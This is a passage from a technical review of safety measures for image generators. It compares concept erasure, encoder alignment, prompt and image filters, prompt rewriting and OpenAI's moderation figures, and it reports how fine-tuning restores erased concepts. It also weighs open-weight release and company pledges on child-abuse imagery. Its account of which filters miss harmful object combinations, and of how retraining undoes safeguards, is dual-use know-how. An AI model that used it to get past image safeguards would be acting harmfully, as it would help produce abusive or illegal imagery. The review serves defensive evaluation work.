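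SAGE provides better evidence than these correlations. It adds two losses to DES, one that penalises any reduction in spread and one that preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The first loss alone raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6% to 74.5%, the second alone raised it to 76.0%, and both together raised it to 75.4%. Direct sexual prompts still produced unsafe output about 1% of the time. The lost ability therefore comes largely from the training objective, which a developer can correct.

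The collapse can't explain every loss. MACE, an erasure method that changes only the backbone and leaves the text encoder intact, scored 62.6% on TIFA. AlignGuard, which also trains the backbone, lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's TIFA score from 79.1% to 75.9%, mostly because the model did worse on objects, activities and attributes. Counting improved slightly.

Friedrich and colleagues found almost no difference in quality between CLIP and Safe-CLIP, but they measured it with FID and similar scores. They also trained their backbone with Safe-CLIP from the start, whereas Yousaf and colleagues put new encoders into a generator whose backbone had been trained with the old one. A backbone trained from scratch might adapt to a more crowded space. Running TIFA on the published models would settle this with fairly little effort.

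### A worse generator can look safer

Losing compositional ability matters more for harmful combinations than for nudity, because a generator that often leaves out an object gets a better defence rate, as the weaker models in TwoHamsters did.

Figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 give a rough idea of the effect's size. In TwoHamsters, the model drew both concepts for 48.6% of the harmful prompts and the harmful combination for 41.5%, so its defence rate was 58.5%. With Safe-CLIP, its success rate at drawing two objects on GenEval fell to about a quarter of the original. If its success on the harmful prompts fell in proportion, both concepts would appear in 12.8% of pictures and the harmful combination in 10.9%. The defence rate would rise to about 89% even though the generator had learned nothing about drugs, while the conditional defence rate would stay at about 15%.

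That calculation is hypothetical because Zhang and colleagues tested content filters, fine-tuned detectors and concept erasure, but not Safe-CLIP. The published results for Safe-CLIP, AlignGuard and T2I-SPO cover general collections of unsafe prompts, and those for SafeText cover only nudity. None of these results shows how well the methods would handle harmful combinations of harmless concepts.

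Text-encoder alignment has one advantage over UCE's edit to the attention weights: the encoder processes the whole prompt, so it can learn to treat "powder" differently after "syringe" without changing the word elsewhere. A developer could pair prompts for drug scenes with safe alternatives and include pharmacies and bakeries among the prompts whose embeddings should stay the same. But the drug prompts and the harmless ones differ only slightly, and a collapsing embedding space loses slight differences first. SAGE preserves these differences better, but its training requires a name for the unsafe concept, such as "nudity", which many harmful combinations lack.

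Preference training looks more promising. For a prompt that asks for a syringe and white powder, the preferred picture could show a pharmacist at work and the rejected one a drug scene. The generator would then learn to draw both objects in a harmless setting, which none of the erasure methods attempts. There may be no inoffensive picture of a mosque and a pig together, in which case the preferred picture would have to leave one of them out. A person or model would also have to judge each pair of pictures, and the training might not carry over to combinations outside the list.

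A fair test would therefore include pairs that the generator wasn't trained on, along with harmless pairs, such as a teapot and the moon, to check whether it can still draw them.

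## Check the request and the finished image

Editing or retraining a generator can damage its ability to draw harmless things, whereas a check outside the generator leaves that ability alone. Checking the finished picture also has an advantage over every earlier measure, because the picture shows whether, for example, a syringe and powder both appear, and in what kind of scene. The drawback is false alarms. A check that can't tell a pharmacy from a drug scene has to pass both or block both.

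### How the checks work

The simplest prompt check compares a request with a blocklist of words. This does little against harmful combinations of ordinary words, because a list that includes "syringe" or "powder" also blocks harmless requests for pictures of nurses and bakers. A text classifier instead checks the whole prompt, and an image classifier checks the finished picture.

Newer checks use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Zhang and colleagues explain in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that a developer can give such a model a written policy without training it for the task, but must write the policy carefully. These models seem well suited to detecting harmful combinations, since they have learned from a lot of text about drugs, stereotypes and insults.

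When a check raises an alarm, the service can refuse the request, withhold the picture, or rewrite the prompt and carry on.

### What ready-made filters catch

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TwoHamsters*, tested seven existing filters, plus one pair of filters that raises an alarm if either member does. The test items were harmful combinations and harmless generated pictures. The paper reports recall, accuracy and precision (the share of alarms that are right), from which one can work out the false-positive rates in the last column:

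| Filter | What it checks | Harmful combinations caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-I | Picture | 0.6% | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.7% | 1.2% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 46.9% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | 35% |
| NSFW-T with Q16 | Both | 92.1% | 35% |

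Stable Diffusion's built-in filter checks for sexual imagery and caught none of the harmful combinations. The two best image filters caught about half. LlavaGuard is also the classifier Friedrich and colleagues used to clean their training set and count unsafe output. If it misses as many combinations in their work, their generators probably produced more of them than the published rates suggest.

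In the first version of the paper, Q16 caught 92% of the violent combinations and 88% of those about self-harm, but only 8% of the sexual ones. LlavaGuard caught 76%, 76% and 10%. Even a classifier that doesn't account for combinations can recognize a razor against an arm as threatening, but a banana with milk looks like ordinary food.

NSFW-T does much better, but it checks only the prompt, so it can't help once a picture is in circulation. The researchers attribute its high recall to training on large collections of openly and indirectly unsafe text. But it caught 98% of the hate prompts, many of which name an ethnic or religious group, and only 65% of the self-harm prompts, so it may be reacting to the mention of a group. If so, it would also block many harmless requests for pictures of Black or Muslim people. A developer could test this with the benchmark's single-concept prompts.

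### The false alarms behind a precision of 97%

NSFW-T with Q16 has a precision of 96.82%, which sounds as if false alarms were rare. But there were hardly any harmless items in the test. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged nothing and was still right 7.88% of the time, so only 7.88% of the items were harmless and 92.12% were harmful. With R for recall, P for precision and h for the share of harmful items, the false-positive rate is

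F = R · h/(1 − h) · (1 − P)/P.

For the pair of filters, this gives 0.921 × 11.69 × 0.0328, or about 35%. Nearly all of these false alarms come from NSFW-T. Adding Q16 raises recall by nine percentage points and causes almost no additional false alarms.

On a real service, most requests are harmless. If π is the share of harmful requests, the share of alarms that are right is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

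If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests would include 1,000 harmful ones. The pair of filters would catch 921 of them but also flag about 353,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. With LlavaGuard, about one alarm in 22 would be correct, but it would miss more than half of the harmful requests. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% or lower, a tenth of LlavaGuard's.

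The benchmark may exaggerate the problem. Its harmless items look more suspicious than the average request because they show things like syringes and cannabis leaves. Some of the harmless pictures may also come from prompts for a harmful combination that the generator didn't produce, and flagging such a prompt is not really a mistake.

However, prompt filters block a lot of ordinary text. In *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) tested two other filters, LatentGuard and GuardT2I, on 3,000 captions of everyday photographs. LatentGuard blocked 13.5% of them and GuardT2I blocked 32.9%.

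Even a small error rate affects many people on a large service. Users make more than three billion pictures a week with OpenAI's generators, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of them would stop about 30 million pictures a week.

### Retrain a filter on harmful combinations

The first version of TwoHamsters attributes the filters' failures to a lack of training data rather than capacity. Its main evidence is that MCCU-ViT, the benchmark's own classifier, caught nearly every harmful combination, while MultiHeaded, which has a similar design, caught 22%. But MCCU-ViT was trained on the same 51 pairs used in the test, so it may simply have learned which pairs are on the list.

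The later version tests this with two retrained filters. In one run, the researchers split the pictures at random, so both halves contained the same pairs. In the other, they trained the filters on half the pairs and tested them on the rest.

| Filter | Recall before retraining | Recall on known pairs | Recall on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

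Both filters lose some recall on unseen pairs, but they still catch about three times as many harmful combinations as before. At first sight, this supports the data explanation fairly well.

MultiHeaded's false alarms make its results less impressive. The paper gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and MultiHeaded's scores imply a precision of 68% on known pairs and 50% on unseen ones. A precision of 68% would be impossible if 92% of the items were harmful, so these tests must have included far more harmless pictures. If a third of the items were harmful, as in the benchmark's set of prompts, MultiHeaded wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless pictures with known pairs and 34% with unseen ones. If half were harmful, the figure for unseen pairs would be 69%, about the same as its recall, and the filter would do no better than chance. Before retraining it had flagged only 0.6%.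 Much of its gain on unseen pairs may therefore come from flagging more pictures overall, whether harmful or harmless.

PerspectiveVision, which is built on a vision-language model, did better. Its precision on known pairs was about 88%, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 6% if a third of the items were harmful. This suggests that the type of model matters as well as the data.

Zhang and colleagues now say that missing data only partly explains the failures, which fits these results. They conclude that a filter for open use has to reason about relations and context, and that collecting more unsafe pictures won't be enough. That may be too pessimistic, because the filters had learned from only about 25 pairs. Sethi and colleagues found that generators learn to combine concepts better from seeing more combinations than from seeing more pictures of the same combinations, and the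 same could well be true of filters. Training on the 1,000 combinations in HarmfulCmb and testing on TwoHamsters would be a much better test of whether missing data explains the failures.

### Ask a model that can reason about the scene

A vision-language model might recognise a drug scene without ever having seen that pair labelled as harmful. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that answer questions about pictures. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) tested such chatbots on SIUO, a benchmark in which the picture and the question are each harmless but a helpful answer would be dangerous. In one example, the picture shows a fire and the user asks for the warmest spot to put their cold hands.

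The researchers built a small training set to teach the models to recognize harm that arises only when a question is combined with an image. A larger model chose 700 photographs and wrote one harmless question and one question of this harmful kind about each, giving 1,400 examples. The correct response was to answer the first question helpfully and refuse the second. The researchers compared the result with Pragma-VL, a much more resource-intensive method that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and about 123,000 annotated items.

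| Model | Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,400 examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,400 examples | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9% | 25.0% |

The method that needed fewer resources gave more safe answers than the other and refused far fewer harmless requests. One likely reason is that it paired each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful question, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything that showed a fire. Someone building an image check could similarly pair a pharmacy scene with a drug scene that contains the same syringe and powder.

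The results don't carry over directly, because these models had to give safe answers, whereas an image check judges pictures. The models are also small by the standards of 2026, and about three in ten answers remained unsafe. The researchers counted refusals of harmless requests by searching for keywords, which is a rough measure. They also warn that a good score doesn't show that the safety is deeply rooted, since people with access to a model's internals can remove it. That risk matters less for a check that runs only on a company's own servers.

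Larger models recognise more of the harm. Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all the harmful sets of pictures in the test by Lv and colleagues, but it also flagged many safe ones. So recognising harm may no longer be the main difficulty for the best models, but they still wrongly flag innocent material that resembles harmful material.

Detectors seem to work better when they are told what to look for. Zhang and colleagues gave a vision-language model with only three billion weights a description of the possible risky elements in each picture, and it classified pictures with 91.8% accuracy, far better than existing detectors. People had written those descriptions in advance, which isn't possible on a live service, but a large language model could write them from each prompt, and the small model could then check the picture. Most risks in the benchmark they used are visible objects, so somebody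 would still have to test the method on harmful combinations.

Checking prompts alone also has a formal limit. Ball and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Rewrite the request instead of refusing it

Rewriting makes a false alarm less costly, because the user gets a slightly different picture instead of a refusal. The method of Lee, Yoon and Kang changes a prompt only if a language model considers it too risky. The language model then proposes several new versions, and the program picks the prompt c′ with the lowest value of

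J(c′) = d(c, c′) + α · max(0, u(c′) − τ).

Here c is the original prompt, d measures how far the new prompt's meaning is from the original's, and u is the language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the new prompt is unsafe. The developer chooses the tolerance τ, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The generator makes an image from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model checks it. If the image fails, the process repeats, up to a fixed number of attempts.

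With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rewriter reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 51% to 4% on AlignGuard's test prompts and from 36% to 6% on I2P. Both results are better than AlignGuard's. The rewriter left 97.7% of ordinary captions unchanged, compared with 25.9% for POSI, an earlier rewriter. Picture quality stayed almost the same.

Lee, Yoon and Kang also prove a limit on any safety measure. If U_old(c) and U_new(c) are the average unsafety of the pictures for a prompt c before and after the measure, then

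U_new(c) ≥ U_old(c) − TV(c),

where TV(c) is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of pictures. To reduce harmful pictures for one prompt from 98% to 1%, a developer has to move at least 97% of the probability to other pictures. This is a modest result, since fewer harmful pictures obviously means different pictures. Its practical value is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. It doesn't require any change to harmless prompts, so a developer who can identify the harmful ones can leave the rest alone.

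The safety figures are weak evidence about harmful combinations, because the researchers counted unsafe pictures with a nudity detector and Q16, which misses almost half of the combinations in TwoHamsters. They also instruct the language model to preserve the main things in the scene and change only the unsafe details. This works when a portrait has a bloody knife in the background, but with a mosque and a pig, the harm comes from putting the main things together. The researchers acknowledge that a rewrite may then have to replace the user's meaning with a safer substitute.

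*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, presents VALOR, a system that includes a check for elements that can be harmless separately but clash together, such as pole dancing in a parliament. The developer writes one list of sensitive places and another of unsuitable acts, and the check flags a prompt if its embedding is close to an entry on each list. A hundred places and a hundred acts cover 10,000 pairs, so the developer doesn't have to list each pair. But the check treats every listed act as unsuitable in every listed place, so it will also flag some innocent pairs.

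On prompts written to test this kind of harm, VALOR missed 11.2% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the safe ones, although another table in the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 0% for the same pair of models. When the researchers had the language model rewrite every prompt, it changed all the safe prompts as well as all the unsafe ones.

The check for clashes probably didn't contribute much. Without it, VALOR missed 12.7% and wrongly flagged 8.5%. Removing one of several checks shouldn't produce more false alarms, so differences this small are probably noise. The rewriting added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt, which is noticeable only with a fast generator.

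### What the checks on a commercial service achieve

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for checks on both the prompt and the finished image. The image check is a monitor model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies.

OpenAI tested the system with 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. A separate grading model judged each picture ten times to decide whether it broke the rules. OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, in which a language model works out the request before the generator draws the picture.

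| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules before any check | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Rule-breaking pictures missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, the picture check misses 12.7% of the rule-breaking pictures and the prompt check misses 22.8%. Only 3.9% get past both, compared with the 2.9% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The two checks mostly fail on different cases, so it makes sense to run both.

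Thinking mode produces far fewer rule-breaking pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one. The checks then catch a smaller share of those that remain, probably because the obvious cases are already gone, and the final rate of rule-breaking pictures is almost the same as without thinking mode.

OpenAI stresses that 99% of the attempts ended safely. The checks account for only a minority of those, since 78% of the pictures in standard mode broke no rule to begin with. A 0.9% failure rate is low for a single attempt, but someone who sent twenty such prompts would have about a 16% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture if all prompts carried the same risk.

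For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a joint analysis of the prompt and any uploaded picture, which can reveal a combination that neither shows alone. On a new set of hostile prompts, the larger of the two 2.5 models showed the user an unsafe picture 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The card also gives results by category, from which one can estimate how many of the unsafe attempts the checks stopped:

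| Category | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column assumes that every blocked attempt was unsafe, so it makes the checks look somewhat better than they are. The checks are nearly perfect for sexual pictures and weakest for wrongdoing, which is probably the category a drug scene would fall under. Whether a picture shows wrongdoing often depends on context, which may explain the gap. The checks did better on hate than the research on filters would suggest, perhaps because the prompts asked for hateful pictures openly.

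These figures are hard to reconcile with TwoHamsters, in which about 96% of GPT-image-2's pictures were harmful when a text request led to both concepts appearing. One explanation is that the two tests use different rules. OpenAI says it has moved away from checking pictures against a list of categories and towards judging the real harm a picture could do. A monitor with that aim would rightly pass a sandstorm over a city or an Asian person beside a formula. Another explanation is that the monitor may miss insults that its policy forbids. To find out which is right, someone would have to give the monitor the 51 pairs together with the policy, and have people judge the pictures under the same policy.

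A developer can probably block particular combinations by giving such a monitor written instructions. After an expert found that some of Images 2.0's diagrams could help a novice make dangerous substances, OpenAI wrote a new policy for biological images and had the monitor apply it to every input and output. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 such images and reports that it performed about as well as the company's checks on text. A policy on syringes and white powder could be much shorter and could include the exception for pharmacies that a list of forbidden pairs leaves out.

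Neither card reports how often the checks block ordinary requests. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's monitor is better than a simple filter at distinguishing harmful scenes from innocent ones, or only stricter. A company could test the monitor on harmless scenes that contain the same objects as the forbidden ones and publish the share it blocks.

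## Test whether the protection survives further training and open release

A safety test covers only the version of the generator that was tested. Developers usually train the model further afterward, for example to make its pictures more attractive, and customers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of pictures) so that it can draw their product or mascot. Once the weights are public, anyone can change them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for some video generators often used for deepfakes mention none of the safety techniques it surveyed.

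A safeguard may survive fine-tuning by an illustrator but fail when someone deliberately tries to remove it, so a developer has to consider both cases.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven of their generators, which had learned from collections with different shares of unsafe images. They used Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 attractive real images that all four of their safety classifiers rated entirely safe. Unsafe output rose in every model anyway. These are the results for the four large training sets:

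| Contamination of the original training set | Unsafe output before fine-tuning | Unsafe output after | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (cleaned) | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% (original) | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced safety most in the cleanest model, whose lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The order of the four models stayed the same, so Friedrich and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces the benefit of cleaning but doesn't erase it. The result is less reassuring for a developer with an ordinary collection, for whom the relevant comparison is between the cleaned model and the original. Cleaning had lowered unsafe output by 4 points in that comparison, but only 1.3 points of the reduction remained after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference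 that small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning increases unsafe output, whatever the fine-tuning pictures show, because it makes a model more capable and its images more realistic. If they are right, choosing those pictures more carefully wouldn't help.

Some of their other results fit this explanation poorly. Unsafe output fell during the original training, while the model was improving, and tripling the size of the backbone hardly changed it. A change of style could explain the increase just as well. The generators had learned from synthetic images, whereas Alchemist contains real ones. The generator trained only on safe real photographs reached 23.1% without fine-tuning, close to the fine-tuned model's 25.3%. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model's images more photographic and so more likely to set off the classifier. Fine-tuning the photograph-trained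 generator on Alchemist would help decide between the two explanations. If a change of style caused the increase, that generator's unsafe output should rise little further.

The fine-tuning was also extremely long for such a small set, at about 1,600 passes through the same pictures. When the researchers repeated it on other hardware with the generator that uses the Safe-CLIP text encoder, the pictures deteriorated into artefacts that the classifier flagged. They then compared the two encoders after only 1,000 steps, or roughly 80 passes. The standard model's unsafe output still rose by 8.7 points, from 15.8% to 24.5%, so excessive training is probably not the main cause. The Safe-CLIP model's unsafe output doubled from 9.2% to 18.6%, but stayed about six points below the standard model's, almost as far as before. The safer encoder seems to keep its advantage better than the cleaner training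 set does, although the researchers didn't test the two over the same length of fine-tuning.

### Erased concepts come back

Edits to a finished model can be more fragile still. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two erasure methods, ESD and the related SDD. They then fine-tuned the edited models on pictures of Pokémon, on pictures from the Naruto cartoons, and on anime-style drawings from the website Danbooru. They had checked by hand that none of these showed exposed body parts. The table gives the share of test pictures that did show them, with the results after fine-tuning averaged over the three sets:

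| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a detachable safety module |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

The unedited model's share was 56.5%, so ordinary fine-tuning undid much of the erasure but not all. It undid more when the new pictures were closer to the erased concept. With ESD, the share rose to 12.0% after training on Pokémon and to 25.3% after training on the Danbooru drawings, which Kim and colleagues chose because they are near the border between safe and unsafe.

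Nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the model had learned the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues infer that further training first moves the weights back towards their original state and only then teaches the model something new. To test this, they subtracted the weights learned in fine-tuning from the original model. It then drew less nudity, which suggests that the subtracted weights encoded the reverse of the safety edit.

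Their remedy follows from this. They store the safety edit as a small set of additional weights, S, which they can take off and put back. Let W₀ be the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning learns its own additional weights, F, while S is attached, and their method learns F* while S is detached:

- ordinary fine-tuning: W₀ + S + F
- detachable module: W₀ + S + F*

F* never trains alongside the safety edit, so there is no edit for it to undo during training. The method kept nudity close to its level before fine-tuning, with little loss of picture quality in tests. It worked less well on prompts for other harmful scenes, where the Q16 classifier rated 41% of pictures inappropriate before fine-tuning, 67% after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the detachable module.

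Whoever does the fine-tuning needs W₀, the unprotected model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can keep W₀ on its own servers and attach the safety module to everything it delivers. But a developer who publishes the weights would have to release the unprotected model, and users could leave the safety module off. Kim and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods in a similar way. Their fine-tuning pictures were harmless but of the same general kind as the erased concept. A model that had unlearned 100 celebrities, for example, trained on pictures of other celebrities. These are four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the share of test pictures that still showed what the method was meant to erase:

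| Method | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after | Unsafe content before | Unsafe content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

Fine-tuning reversed ESD almost completely but hardly affected UCE, which rewrites the attention weights in one calculation. Suriyakumar and colleagues think UCE lasts because it directly links a celebrity's name to something more general, such as "a person", and changes nothing else. This suits concepts tied to a word, but for unsafe content, UCE left about two thirds of the pictures unsafe even before fine-tuning, so there was little protection to lose. However, *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts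 erased with ESD or UCE can return after light training aimed at bringing them back.

Some fine-tuned models drew erased objects that the prompt didn't ask for, such as a car when the prompt was for an aeroplane. A developer who tests only prompts that name the erased concept would miss this.

The researchers explain the return of concepts with a simplified, linear diffusion model. Erasure clears a set of directions in the model's internal space, and fine-tuning pushes the weights along directions of its own. If the erasure was perfect, the push into the cleared directions has a size of at least

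2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ,

where 1 − α_t is the share of noise in the picture at step t, and γ is the smallest overlap between a fine-tuning direction and the cleared ones. They conclude that any overlap at all brings some of the concept back. The formula guarantees less than that, because γ is zero as soon as one fine-tuning direction lies at right angles to the cleared ones. Still, it is a plausible account of why similar pictures do more damage, and it matches what Kim and colleagues saw with the Danbooru drawings.

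Newer methods try to make the edit last. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an unedited model on harmless subjects and found that some attention heads, the small units that make up an attention layer, barely changed. In edited models, the same heads tended to drift back towards their original behaviour during fine-tuning, so an erasure stored in them is easily lost. The paper's method, SHACE, therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads and makes the edit elsewhere.

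Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. On their basic measure, the share of images that still showed guns rose from 2% to 24% with ESD, from 8% to 10% with UCE, and from 0% to 6% with SHACE when the most stable heads were frozen. With no heads frozen, SHACE's rate rose from 0% to 34%. The choice of heads may matter less than Li and colleagues believe. Freezing 30 heads at random gave 4% after fine-tuning, slightly better than freezing the most stable ones, though it did much worse on a harder test with hostile prompts. They acknowledge that SHACE and similar edits cannot guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

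All three studies erased single concepts, styles or broad categories of harm, not combinations of concepts. An edit that stops a model from drawing syringes with white powder could well be more fragile, because the model keeps both concepts and further training on harmless pictures may strengthen the link between them. A pharmacy that fine-tunes the model on photographs of its counter might undo the edit without noticing. A developer can test whether the edit lasts by fine-tuning the edited model on several harmless sets, including one that shows both objects in innocent scenes, and then repeating the original tests for the pair and for each object alone.

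### The dispute over open-weight models

Friedrich and colleagues call training-time measures "the more durable ones" for open-weight releases, because anyone who downloads a model can discard its external checks. Users did this with the first Stable Diffusion, whose built-in content filter *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes as trivial to disable. Users can't discard the filtering of the training data in the same way, but fine-tuning can undo part of its effect, as Friedrich and colleagues' own experiment shows.

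The best evidence that filtering can last comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed 8–9% of the documents. The models kept their other abilities but did much worse on harmless questions used to estimate dangerous knowledge.

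Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text left those scores unchanged but quickly undid a safeguard added after training. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added later. But they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. An image generator that accepts uploads might similarly use a photograph from the user to make up for a concept missing from its training data.

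This result has influenced advice on AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that removing harmful training examples is ten times as effective as later defences against harmful retraining, but may reduce useful abilities. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues when discussing image generators, but warn that further training can undo this protection too.

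Creţu and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion after filtering pictures of children out of the training data. After further training, the filtered generators needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered ones to draw a child wearing glasses. They also show that further training can introduce a missing concept even if the filter was perfect, so better detectors wouldn't solve this problem.

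They express the goal for any such defence as

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max,

where t₁ is the time needed to change the model, t₂ the time per picture, Q the number of attempts, and t_max the time that misuse should take at the least. On a closed service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, t₁ is zero and only the attempts count. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues want t₁ to approach the effort of training a new model from scratch. Existing methods of adapting a generator need far less.

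The two findings are compatible, mostly because the material filtered out is so different. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount of training, and they expect suitable data to be the main obstacle. The harmless research datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Pictures of an everyday subject such as syringes cost almost nothing, and anyone who wants to teach a generator about them again can find them in a medical supplier's catalogue.

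The protection probably also depends on what the model has to learn. Answering questions about biology requires many connected facts, while drawing a syringe requires only its appearance, and a generator that can draw glass, needles and plastic tubes has already learned most of that. This is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have repeated O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with images. A harmless version would be to remove an obscure musical instrument from one generator's training data, erase it from another generator after training, and compare how much further training each needs to draw it.

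| Study | What the developer removed | After harmless further training | After deliberate retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues (text) | Specialist biology documents | Protection unchanged | Resists up to 10,000 steps |
| Friedrich and colleagues (images) | Pictures a classifier called unsafe | Much of the benefit lost | Not tested |
| Creţu and colleagues (images) | Most pictures of children | Not tested | No protection left |
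| Suriyakumar and colleagues (images) | Concepts, by editing the finished model | From almost no loss to almost total loss | Not tested |

Friedrich and colleagues' filter also left more unwanted material in the training data, so fine-tuning could bring out an ability that their cleaned generator already had. A filtered generator may also already be able to draw harmful combinations of ordinary objects, in which case it hardly matters whether the protection survives further training. Protection from component filtering is more likely to last when the missing component is rare and pictures of it are hard to obtain.

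A safeguard that people can remove may still prevent some harm, because many won't take the trouble. Kamachee and colleagues make this argument for sexual deepfakes. Among ten families of open video generators, they found that one accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual models on a large model-sharing site and an archive of it. Another, Mochi 1, accounted for 13.6% of the results for ordinary models but only 0.7% for sexual ones. People apparently choose to retrain a generator that already suits them rather than whichever one is at hand. The figures don't show whether safeguards caused the difference, since the generators also vary in quality and available tools.

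Kamachee and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion became a common tool for making sexual deepfakes, while they know of no such large-scale use of DALL·E 2. OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data, but it also kept the weights private and checked prompts and pictures, so the comparison can't show how much the filtering contributed.

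## Find out what laws and industry commitments require

A developer's choice of safeguards also depends on the law and the company's own commitments. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned generators that readily produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse imagery and lack adequate safeguards against doing so. Most other rules are voluntary or apply to people who misuse a generator rather than to its developer.

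A rule can cover the training data, the model or the finished picture. The distinction matters because a company can keep a promise about its training data and still release a generator that combines harmless parts into a forbidden picture.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI's *Adopting safety by design principles* (2024) lists ten companies that committed to principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI. Thorn let companies commit either to these general principles alone or to both the principles and a separate set of more specific recommended measures. Creţu and colleagues are therefore only loosely correct when they write that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two organisations' recommendations, which include keeping images of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content.

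A company that accepts the principles commits to "addressing the risk" that arises when a training set contains both children and adult sexual content. It could arguably do that by checking prompts, since only the recommended measures, not the principles themselves, call for separating the two. Stability AI expressly promises this separation for its image, video and audio models. Meta (2024) commits to the principles "to be applied as appropriate" and promises progress updates.

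Thorn's recommendations differ by type of model. For open-source models, it advises "best efforts" to keep the two kinds of picture apart. For models that make people in films look younger, it advises leaving out adult sexual content altogether. For closed services, it recommends checking prompts and generated pictures for abuse material.

The principles explicitly cover the harm that comes from combining depictions of children with adult sexual content, but no other combination. Thorn encourages readers to consider how its advice might apply to other harms, such as terrorism and intimate images of adults, but the companies' pledge doesn't cover those.

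### What the companies report having done

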